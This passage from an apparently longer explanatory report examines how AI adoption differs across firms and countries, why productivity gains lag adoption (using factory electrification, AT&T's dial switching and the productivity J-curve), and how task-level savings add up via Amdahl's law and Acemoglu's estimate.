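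Skills in using AI can also become outdated. A later Anthropic report compares how people wrote blog posts and articles in chats with Claude and in Claude Code. The median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session needed a single instruction. Someone who had spent a year learning to steer a chatbot through long exchanges would have less of an advantage over a beginner once both used Claude Code. Knowing which tasks are worth handing over and how to check the results will probably stay useful for longer.

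So an early start probably matters most where it leads a firm to change things a competitor cannot buy, such as its data or procedures. Even then, the ChatGPT study suggests that well-organised firms might have led no matter when they started.

The Census figures show no sign so far that smaller firms are catching up. Between early 2026 and October, AI use rose by about a third among firms with at least 250 workers and by slightly less among all firms, so the gap in percentage points grew. However, the published rates are averages for whole groups, and the Bureau draws a new sample every year, so they cannot show whether the firms that began using AI in 2023 are still ahead.

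## How AI use differs between countries and regions

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is about as wide as the gap between the largest and smallest American firms, where the largest are almost twice as likely to use AI. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. Its latest estimates, published in September 2026, cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

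In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the "Global North" (wealthy industrial countries) and 16.2% in the "Global South" (most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). Ireland, France and Norway were just below 50%.

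The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, ranked 21st in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0% of its working-age population using AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). It also ranked 21st in the first quarter, with 31.3%, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 17.8% worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

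Roughly two-thirds of AI users nevertheless live in the poorer countries of the South, because only about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in the North. Both figures follow from the worldwide, northern and southern usage rates.

### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft estimates how many people in a country use AI from a sample of Windows users who share usage data. It counts how many of them visit AI sites, then scales the result up to the whole country, as *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. Suppose half of the people in the sample use AI, and 60% of the country's working-age population has a computer. Microsoft would estimate that 30% of that population uses AI on a computer. If the country's phones carry half as much web traffic as its computers, Microsoft assumes that half as many people, 15%, use AI on a phone.

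Some people use AI on both a computer and a phone. Microsoft assumes the two habits are independent, so it subtracts 30% × 15% = 4.5% from the 45% total and gets 40.5%. But people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone too. If every phone user in the example also used AI on a computer, the true figure would be 30%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overestimate use for this reason, though they expect the error to be slight.

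Privacy settings also affect the result. In parts of Europe, most people refuse to share their data, so Microsoft blends those countries' figures with the global average. Suppose people in the invented country are half as likely to share data as people elsewhere, and 30% of sampled users worldwide use AI. Microsoft would replace the country's 50% with 40%, halfway between its own figure and the global one, and the final estimate would fall from 40.5% to about 33%. The blending makes countries look more alike than they are and could push a country many places down the ranking.

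Misra and colleagues did not make separate estimates for countries with very little data. They combined Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda into a single East African region, so a map of the results doesn't show whether Tanzanians use AI more than Eritreans. Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) counts anyone who visited any of 19 AI tools even once as a user. The estimates therefore measure how many people use AI but not how much they use it. They also miss AI that people use inside other software.

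Microsoft's figure for the United States, 33.0%, looks too low. In the Harvard survey of individuals, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026. If about seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, those workers make up 28% of the working-age population. For Microsoft's figure to be right, the students, homemakers and employees who use AI only outside work would have to make up less than 5% of that population. The estimates are probably good enough to distinguish Norway from East Africa, but a difference of a few points between two rich countries may not be real.

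### Whether the gap is widening

The table shows that whether the gap between North and South is widening depends on how one measures it. Each of Microsoft's recent editions describes the gap as widening.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
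| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025, based on increases of 1.8 and 1.0 percentage points. Relative to their starting levels, the two grew at almost the same rate, 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South. The ratio between their adoption levels barely changed over the whole period, so the South is not catching up, but it is not clearly falling further behind in proportional terms either.

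AI use is still rising quickly among the leading countries. The number of countries where use was above 30% rose from 18 to 26 in a single quarter, Hwang reported for the Korean news site DigitalToday.

Anthropic's usage index divides a place's share of all Claude use by its share of working-age people. An index of 1 means that use is proportional to working-age population. A country with 2% of the world's working-age people and 6% of Claude use has an index of 3, while one with 10% of the people and 2% of the use has an index of 0.2.

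The index measures total use rather than the number of users, so a few programmers who use AI heavily can raise a country's score a lot. It also covers only one company's product, so a country where people prefer ChatGPT or a Chinese model appears to use little AI.

Anthropic found that a country with 1% more income per head tends to score about 0.7% higher on the index. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per head of another would use Claude about five times as much per person.

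In January 2026 Anthropic reported that AI use was converging across American states, growing faster where it had been low, but was not converging across countries. The country finding agrees with the nearly constant ratio in Microsoft's data, and is more credible because the two companies measure different things. States may be converging because they share a language, a currency, federal law and many employers, or because their incomes differ much less than those of countries. Use still varies within the United States, and Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* introduced estimates for individual states and counties.

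### Income and connectivity

Misra and colleagues ranked countries by income per head and by AI use, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. Part of this link comes from the method, because Microsoft multiplies AI use by the availability of computers, which is lower in poor countries. The estimate could therefore be too low for a country where people mostly use AI on phones. Still, people without a device or a connection can't use a chatbot.

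Microsoft's figures allow a rough check of how much connectivity matters. About 90% of people in the North are online and 66% in the South, and about 70% and 48% have basic digital skills. Dividing AI use in the first quarter of 2026 by these shares gives:

| Out of every 100 | North: AI users | South: AI users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people | 27.5 | 15.4 | 1.79 |
| Internet users | 31 | 23 | 1.30 |
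| People with basic digital skills | 39 | 32 | 1.23 |

More than half of the proportional gap disappears when the comparison is limited to people who are online, and most of the rest remains among those with digital skills. Connecting everyone might not narrow the gap as much, because people in poor countries who are already online tend to be richer, younger and better educated than those who are not. The next hundred million people to go online would probably use AI less than current users do.

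Electricity is less often the obstacle, since about 89% of people in the South have it. Even so, a gap like this can take a long time to close, because a village with power may still have no affordable data plan.

Income and connectivity do not explain large differences in AI use among rich countries. In early 2026, the AI user share was 31.2% in Denmark and 48.6% in Norway, a similar country in most respects. In mid-2025, Jordan and Costa Rica had shares of about 25% each, well ahead of Japan.

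### The test case of South Korea, Thailand and Japan

Chatbots work best in languages with a lot of text online. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites earlier research in which countries whose languages are poorly represented in training data had about half the adoption rate of other countries. After adjustment for income, demographics and internet access, adoption in these countries was 20% lower than expected. It would take a further 37.5% reduction to halve adoption, so language may explain a real part of the difference, but those countries' other disadvantages seem to explain more.

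Microsoft says better language support was a key driver of the rapid growth in AI use in Asia, led by South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Models have improved greatly in Japanese. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and about 50% in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese. South Korea's usage rate rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than its predecessors.

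If language were the main cause, these three countries should have gained more than countries whose languages the models already handled well. The table compares their growth over a year. The mid-2025 figures for Japan and Thailand are calculated from Microsoft's published growth rates.

| Country | Mid-2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Gain in points | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 40.6% | 14.7 | 57% |
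| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 73.3% | 13.9 | 23% |
| France | 40.9% | 49.6% | 8.7 | 21% |
| Japan | 16.8% | 24.7% | 7.9 | 47% |
| United States | 26.3% | 33.0% | 6.7 | 25% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 13.4% | 4.3 | 47% |
| World | 15.1% | 18.8% | 3.7 | 25% |

South Korea stands out for its growth in AI use, both in percentage points and in proportion to its starting rate. Japan gained fewer points than France, and Thailand gained only slightly more than the world as a whole. Proportionally, however, use in Japan and Thailand grew almost twice as fast as in the world as a whole, and proportional growth is the fairer comparison near the start of an S-shaped curve. But high proportional growth is easier to achieve from a low starting rate.

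The evidence for Thailand is especially weak. Microsoft supports its explanation with a test of models in 14 languages, but Thai is not one of them. The test does include Swahili and Yoruba, yet Microsoft's spring list of the 15 fastest-growing countries included none in Africa. The list did include El Salvador, where people speak Spanish, a language chatbots have long handled well. It also included Russia and Iran, but Microsoft has little data on either.

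The growth of AI use in Japan only loosely matches the timing of improvements in models' Japanese. GPT-5, released in August 2025, already scored as well in Japanese as in English, but the country's usage rate rose by just over two points between the first and second halves of that year and then by 3.4 points in the first quarter of 2026. People may well need some months to discover that a chatbot has become good at their language. But new national policies were also taking effect at the time, and Microsoft mentions these policies as well as a wider choice of AI products.

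Besides handling Korean better, GPT-5 was a stronger model in general, and its release greatly increased the use of reasoning models. A rise in South Korean AI use after August 2025 could come from any of these changes. To isolate the effect of language, one could compare Koreans who work comfortably in English with those who don't. If better Korean caused the rise, use should have risen much more in the second group.

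Better language support probably helped increase AI use in South Korea and Japan, where nearly everyone was already online and could start using an improved chatbot immediately. It is a much less convincing explanation for growth across Asia as a whole. Daepp and Slaughter provide more direct evidence that language affects how people use AI. In conversations from 2024, people in Asian and African countries used English far more than the number of English speakers there would suggest, particularly where models were bad at the local language. People who knew English could switch to it, but everyone else had to use a worse chatbot or go without.

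### Jobs, rules and management

A country with many programmers and lawyers has more work that AI can help with than one with many farmers and builders. But people in similar jobs use AI at very different rates from country to country. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares workers in 35 European countries by how exposed their occupations are, meaning how much of the work generative AI could in principle do. In every country, workers in more exposed jobs were more likely to use AI. But the same increase in exposure raised the probability of use by about 16 percentage points in Norway and by only about 2 in Romania and Portugal.

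With Norway's mix of jobs, Romania would probably still use much less AI than Norway. The contrast is partly arithmetical, since a country where hardly anyone uses AI can't have large differences in use between occupations. Workers' skills also matter. Across the whole sample, with a different measure of exposure, the link between exposure and use shrank by 44% after adjusting for workers' education, seniority and computer use, and by 57% after further adjustments for employment status and workplace size.

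Surveys of workers and firms in *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) show that American workers use AI more than European workers. Differences in the mix of workers and firms explain a substantial part of this gap, but not all of it. Both within and between countries, workers also used AI more where firms managed staff in a more structured way and where employers actively encouraged its use.

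This finding is hopeful for Europe if the effect is causal, because encouraging workers to use AI costs less than building a new power grid or training a generation of programmers. But the effect may not be causal, since firms whose work suits AI have more reason to encourage its use, and well-managed firms may have more of that work.

Bick and colleagues also found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, in both the United States and Europe. AI may not have caused that growth, because software and finance could have adopted AI early and also grown quickly for reasons that predate it. A correlation across industries also isn't enough to estimate how much a country would gain by raising its adoption rate.

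The survey results seem to contradict Microsoft's, which showed much higher AI use in France, Spain, Ireland and Britain than in the United States. This is partly because Microsoft counts any use, including homework and holiday plans, while the surveys measure use at work. Microsoft's American figure is also probably too low, as the Harvard survey suggests. The surveys are the better guide to use at work because they rely on people's own answers instead of inferences from web traffic.

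Regulation could also help explain the contrast. The European Union has stricter rules on data and AI than the United States. If Microsoft's ranking is even roughly right, those rules have not stopped Europeans from using chatbots. They may hinder companies, whose lawyers have to approve what happens to customers' data, more than people at home. None of these studies isolates the effect of regulation, though. Misra and colleagues only list it among the possible reasons for low use in the United States and Denmark, along with public sentiment, education and the way workplaces adopt AI.

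### Early arrival, uneven use

For two centuries, new technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner, while the gap in how intensively countries used them grew, according to Comin and Mestieri. AI has continued the first trend. Daepp and Slaughter studied users of Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, between April and September 2024. In each of 227 countries and territories, they found at least 50 people who had held five or more conversations with it. This was less than two years after ChatGPT came out, whereas the internet, the fastest technology to spread in Comin and Mestieri's study, took an average of six years to reach a country.

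People in low-income countries used generative AI little, even though it arrived there early. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that these countries made up less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, although they have roughly 8% of the world's population. Dividing the share of visits by the share of population, much as Anthropic's index does, gives about 0.1.

The adoption rate in the Global South is now 56% of the northern rate. Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity would also count how much each person uses AI. If the average southern user used AI half as much as the average northern user, the South's overall intensity would be 28% of the North's, close to the quarter that their trend implies for a technology from the 1980s. Nobody has published a reliable figure for average use per user across the whole South.

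OpenAI has published a partial comparison of countries. Among more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT the most, some used about three times as much of its models' reasoning per person as others. That is less than the sevenfold gap OpenAI found between heavy and typical subscribers, but country averages vary less than individuals do. The comparison also leaves out the countries with the least use, where the gaps are likely to be largest.

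People in poor and rich countries also used Copilot for different things. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, and it tended to make up a larger share of use in poorer ones. Leisure took a larger share in richer countries. Research on the early internet found something like the opposite among individuals, with better-educated people more inclined to use it for email and news and others for entertainment. If students in poor countries are learning from chatbots, they could benefit for decades. But the schoolwork category counts any question that looks like an assignment, so it includes students who have the chatbot do their homework. Early AI users in poor countries may also be unusually likely to be students.

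The present gap may be mostly a delay. The South's adoption rate rose by 3.1 percentage points in the year to mid-2026. At that pace it would reach the North's current level in about four years, or in about three if it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. That would be a very short delay by historical standards. However, the North's rate will have risen by then, and the ceiling could be much lower in the South, where a third of people are offline. A late start and a low ceiling cannot be distinguished in early data, and a region can have both, as Louisiana's corn farmers did.

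## Why gains arrive later than adoption

Even in a rich country, firms can adopt a technology decades before they gain much from it. American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the engineering press of the time to reconstruct what they did in between.

### Three ways to use an electric motor

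In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually powered every machine. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor turned the old shafts and drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but its weavers worked much as before.

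In the 1890s, some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors in about 40 workshops, and each workshop could stop its shafts when it had no work. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving lowered those costs by less than 1%.

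The last step was to put a motor on each machine and take down the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the product needed them. Cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building because there were no belts overhead, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. Manufacturers often reported 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, but they explain why the coal bill had stopped mattering. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

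The table combines Devine's figures for electricity and productivity, with productivity in 1899 set to 100.

| Year | Electric share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electricity's share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points in the decade to 1919 and by 25 in the next. Output per hour rose by 12% in the first decade and 72% in the second. Adoption was about equally fast in both, so something else must explain the difference. Devine's evidence suggests that it was how factories used their motors, because a separate motor for each machine became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. That date is an inference from technical debates and textbooks, as nobody collected full statistics on how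 factories distributed their power.

### Why manufacturers waited

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used the history of factory electrification to suggest why computers had not yet raised productivity much. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to old factories that were "still serviceable" and so unprofitable to replace.

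Waiting could be rational even for an owner who knew that electricity was better. Suppose a steam-driven mill costs $80,000 a year to run, and a new electric mill could make the same goods for $65,000. If paying off the new mill adds $25,000 a year, the total is $90,000, so the owner should keep the old one. A newcomer has to pay for a new mill either way. If steam and electric mills cost the same to build, the newcomer would pay $105,000 a year for steam and $90,000 for electricity, and so should choose electricity. The technology therefore spreads as old mills wear out and new ones open.

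Manufacturers also depended on changes in other industries. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, power companies supplied 57% of that capacity, and their prices had fallen substantially in real terms. Some also offered advice. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms could build single-storey factories designed around individual motors.

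Part of the delay is simple arithmetic. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after half of its diffusion is complete. Suppose it cuts costs by a fraction s wherever firms use it, and its share of output follows a logistic curve up to 100%. Productivity then grows fastest when that share reaches

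D = (1 − √(1 − s)) / s

With a saving of 20%, productivity growth would peak at 53% adoption. Electricity reached that level in about 1919, so the timing fits. But growth would approach its peak gradually, and at 25% adoption it would already be about 70% as fast as at the peak. Productivity growth in American manufacturing instead rose from around 1% a year to more than 5%. David also warned that such matches in timing may be coincidences, and that a surge after the halfway mark is not guaranteed.

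### How much of the surge came from electricity

David and Wright name a second cause of the 1920s surge. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour and keep their best workers, whatever powered their machines. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which fits both explanations.

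These figures are national totals. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, tested the explanation on individual factories, using reports from 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by 10% and their total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by 9%, relative to mills that did not.

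Total factor productivity in American manufacturing rose by 76% between 1919 and 1929. If every factory had gained 9% from electricity in that decade, that would explain only about 15% of the rise. Earlier estimates from national data, which Damron cites, put electricity's share at a quarter to a half.

The mill data may miss some of the largest gains. The 9% comes from mills that switched, so it leaves out what new mills gained by starting with electricity. Cotton mills may also have had less to gain than, say, car factories. The data do support David's main point, because fully electrified mills had a larger lead over unelectrified mills than those that also kept steam or water power. Extra machinery and power explain little of the gain, so Damron credits most of it to reorganisation. Mills that ran on water power were less likely to electrify than those that ran on steam, which Damron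 takes as a sign that money already sunk in old equipment discouraged owners from switching.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Factory owners could install a motor first and rebuild later, but sometimes a firm has to reorganise before it can use a technology at all, which delays adoption itself. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied such a case at AT&T, whose Bell companies served nearly 80% of American telephones by 1932.

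Early telephone calls went through an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that could do this. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and replaced its last local operators on Santa Catalina Island, California, in 1978.

AT&T had good reason to adopt mechanical switching quickly. A network of n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. As cities grew, the company needed more operators per call, with better training. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its staff. Its engineers expected mechanical switching to cut the number of operators it needed by 70 to 80%.

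For much of the first 30 years, the machines were not good enough. In trials in the early 1900s, they saved little money and did not improve the service, and they did not match operators for speed and accuracy until around 1917. AT&T had also built its whole business around operators, who did much more than connect calls.

| What operators did | What AT&T had to change |
|---|---|
| Took the name of an exchange and a four-digit number from the caller | Telephone numbers, directories and dials |
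| Timed calls and wrote the billing tickets | Call monitoring and cost accounting |
| Looked up numbers and helped with emergencies and failed calls | Separate information, emergency and assistance services |
| Connected the call, so that callers only had to speak | Handsets, and the habits of millions of customers |
| Worked switchboards in every exchange | Wiring, maintenance staff and sometimes the building |

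Some of the solutions look trivial in hindsight. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name, but a dial with only digits gave them no way to enter one. AT&T put letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the start of the name. The company also used newspapers, radio and demonstrations to teach people to dial. Some customers resented doing the operator's work, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

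AT&T made its own equipment and had plenty of capital and capable managers, so a lack of money or a dispute with a supplier can't explain the delay. Regulation is a more plausible explanation, although Feigenbaum and Gross argue that it encouraged investment in equipment, since AT&T could use such spending to justify higher prices. Still, as a monopoly, AT&T could take its time without losing many customers to a rival with a better service.

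Reorganisation better explains why the Bell system was slow to start automating than why it took so long to finish. Dial service reached 32% of the system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the rest took another 38 years. In a small town, a few operators could connect everyone cheaply, so automation did not pay until the switches improved or the town grew. But some independent companies installed Strowger's switches early in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.

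Feigenbaum and Gross use this history to extend a distinction that other economists had drawn for AI. A "point solution" fits into an existing task without changing the rest of the work, while a "system solution" requires changes to many tasks at once. An AI that drafts letters for an employee to check is a point solution. An AI that settles customers' complaints from start to finish is closer to the telephone switch, because it needs access to accounts, authority to pay refunds and someone to take responsibility for its mistakes. A firm can adopt a point solution in a day and count as an AI user in every survey before it has done most of the reorganisation that a system solution requires.

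### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this puzzle is predictable with any general-purpose technology, because firms must make large complementary investments that accountants mostly do not record as investments.

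Suppose a firm produces 100 units of output from 100 hours of work. For two years it moves 5 of those hours to training staff, tidying its data and writing new procedures, and measured output falls to 95. In the third year, with this redesign finished, all 100 hours go back to ordinary work and output rises to 112.

The 5 hours a year spent on the redesign are the unmeasured investment. If the firm had spent them building a machine for its own use, statisticians would have counted the machine as output. If they valued the redesign in the same way, the firm's output would be 95 units of goods plus 5 units of investment, or 100 in total, so its measured productivity would not have fallen.

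After two years, the firm owns new procedures and skills that cost it 10 units. Suppose this asset, like a machine, costs 20% of its value a year in upkeep and interest, or 2 units. From the third year, the firm uses 102 units of input, but the statistics count only 100.

| Period | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Measured input | Unmeasured input | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
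|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| From year 3 | 112 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by 18%, roughly in the shape of a J, while corrected productivity stays level and then rises by 10%. Measured productivity therefore understates progress during the redesign and overstates it afterwards. If hidden investment eventually settles at a steady level, the error disappears, even though firms keep investing.

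The correction assumes that the redesign reduces output only through the hours people spend on it. If the redesign also disrupts everyone else's work and lowers output by another 3 units, measured output falls to 92 and corrected output to 97. Those 3 units were never produced, so better accounting could not add them back.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the stock market to estimate hidden investment. If a firm that buys $1 million of computers becomes $3 million more valuable, they infer that it has also built up $2 million of skills and procedures that its accounts do not show. The method depends on investors being right. It overestimates hidden investment if they are merely excited about technology or expect a firm to profit from weak competition.

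Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this adjustment, mostly for software, put the level of American productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, so the statistics had not yet begun to overstate growth decades after firms started buying computers. The estimated effects for AI were still small.

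### Whether AI adopters show the dip and the recovery

The most detailed evidence comes from American manufacturing before ChatGPT. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of plants used AI in 2021, based on a compulsory survey of about 28,500 plants. Factory AI might be a camera system that learns to spot defects, or software that predicts demand.

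*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys from 2017 and 2021 with official records of plants' performance. After controlling for size, age, computer equipment and many other factors, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between plants) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

The true loss could be larger, because plants that expect to gain from AI are the most likely to adopt it. When McElheran and colleagues tried to correct for this, using plants' reports of whether a lack of AI skills had held them back, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on having those skills. It is valid only if the skill shortage affects productivity solely through adoption, which is hard to verify. An April 2025 draft by McElheran and colleagues had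 put the loss at around 60 percentage points. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

At least part of the dip was a real loss. AI use led to more half-finished goods on the factory floor, a sign that production was running less smoothly. Plants also bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked, such as tracking production targets.

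There is also some evidence of a recovery. Between 2017 and 2021, output per worker grew about 2% more at younger plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%.

But the study does not track the same plants through losses and recovery. It lacks the year each plant adopted AI, and its performance data end in 2022, so it cannot show when, or whether, a typical plant recovered its losses. The later growth was also measured only among surviving plants. If AI contributed to some plants' closing, the growth figures leave them out.

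Evidence on newer AI is even more limited. The developers who took part in both of METR's trials went from being slower with AI to being possibly faster, which looks like a small J-curve. But their tools improved between the trials, so the change may not reflect learning. Nine in ten executives in four countries reported no effect on productivity, neither a dip nor a recovery. Most of their firms may not have begun the kind of redesign that would cause either.

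### Telling a J-curve from a technology that does not pay

In its second year, a firm that will eventually reach 112 has the same figures as one that will only return to its starting level of 100. Supporters of AI can therefore explain disappointing results by saying that the gains are still coming. A J-curve is more than an excuse only if it makes predictions that would prove false if the technology were useless.

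The most basic of these is that the firm did invest. Training, redesign and data work take hours that a firm could record, even if accountants do not treat them as an asset. If output fell and the firm did none of this work, investment does not explain the fall.

Firms that reorganise should also end up ahead of those that only buy the tool, as fully electrified mills did. Simply comparing the two groups can mislead, because well-managed firms are more likely to reorganise and would probably have done better anyway. A more convincing test would be to give many firms the same AI, offer a random half help with redesign, and follow all of them for several years, including those that give up or close.

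The recovery also has to be large enough to cover the cost of the hidden asset, which for the firm in the example means an extra 2 units a year. If its output rose only from 95 to 101, the firm would have been better off without AI, even though the chart would show a large recovery.

It is harder to say how long the gains will take. Factory electrification took more than three decades to show large gains, and a forecast that allows that long is almost impossible to refute. AI models also change every few months, so a firm may have to keep spending 5 of its 100 hours on redesign permanently, unless AI can do much of that work itself. Even then, the gains should eventually show. If the other 95 hours each yielded 1.12 units, measured output would be about 106, still well above the original 100. If firms have been redesigning for years and output remains at 95, the more likely explanation is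 that the technology is not worthwhile for them.

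## How gains on some tasks add up to gains for the economy

Reorganising work doesn't remove the limit set by tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose an architect spends 20 hours a week on drawings and 20 on site visits and meetings with planners. If AI makes the drawings ten times faster, they take 2 hours, but the visits and meetings still take 20. The week's work then takes 22 hours instead of 40, so the architect works about 1.8 times as fast.

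### Amdahl's law

The general formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about processors in 1967. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The architect's overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If the drawings took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 2. Using AI for more of the work helps far more than making it faster at the same half. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the architect would be ten times as fast.

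A bottleneck task is one that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the total gain. Automating the last few bottlenecks raises output the most. Suppose AI takes over one more percentage point of the original work every year and does it instantly. Output per hour rises by 1% in the first year, 2% in the 51st, 11% in the 91st and 100% in the 99th. The gains grow because each percentage point is a larger fraction of the work people still have to do.

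That late surge requires AI to do its share almost instantly. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, the total speed-up can never exceed tenfold, and raising AI's share of the work from 98% to 99% increases output by 8%, rather than the 100% it would if AI were instant. The time people spend checking AI's work also counts as remaining work, and long tasks can need a lot of checking because errors accumulate.

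### Adding up small savings

Cautious estimates for a whole economy use a simpler rule, in which the gain equals the share of work affected times the average saving. About 32% of American employment is in firms that use AI. Suppose AI helps with 10% of the hours in those firms and saves 30% of the time. The total saving is 0.32 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 1% of labour costs. (The 10% and the 30% are invented.)

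For savings this small, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.0097, almost the same as the additive rule, but the two diverge as the savings grow. Cutting the time needed by 90% means producing ten times as much per hour, which the additive rule counts as a gain of 90%.

Economists justify the rule with Hulten's theorem. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the rule as a product of four numbers: the share of work that AI can do, the part of that share worth automating, labour's share of costs, and the gain per task. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024. The table gives its inputs.

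| Input | Value | Basis | Still current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI, weighted by wages | 20% | Ratings of what language models could do in 2023 | No, models can do much more |
| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision | No, the price of a given capability has fallen about 13-fold a year |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | Experiments with early AI assistants | Doubtful, since the tools have changed completely |
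| Labour's share of costs | 53% | National statistics | Yes |

Multiplying these together gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.1% a year. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the first three would multiply it by eight, to about 5% over the decade. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. So Acemoglu's figure is best read as a reasonable calculation about the AI of 2023. Even with better inputs, the rule would still treat each task as separate and leave out new products and faster research.

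### Weak links

Most work is not separable in that way. A hospital with instant paperwork still needs nurses. Economists call such tasks complements, and they measure how easily one task can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, an economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1, substitution is just easy enough to keep each task's share of spending constant when prices change. Above 1, spending shifts towards the tasks that have become cheaper.

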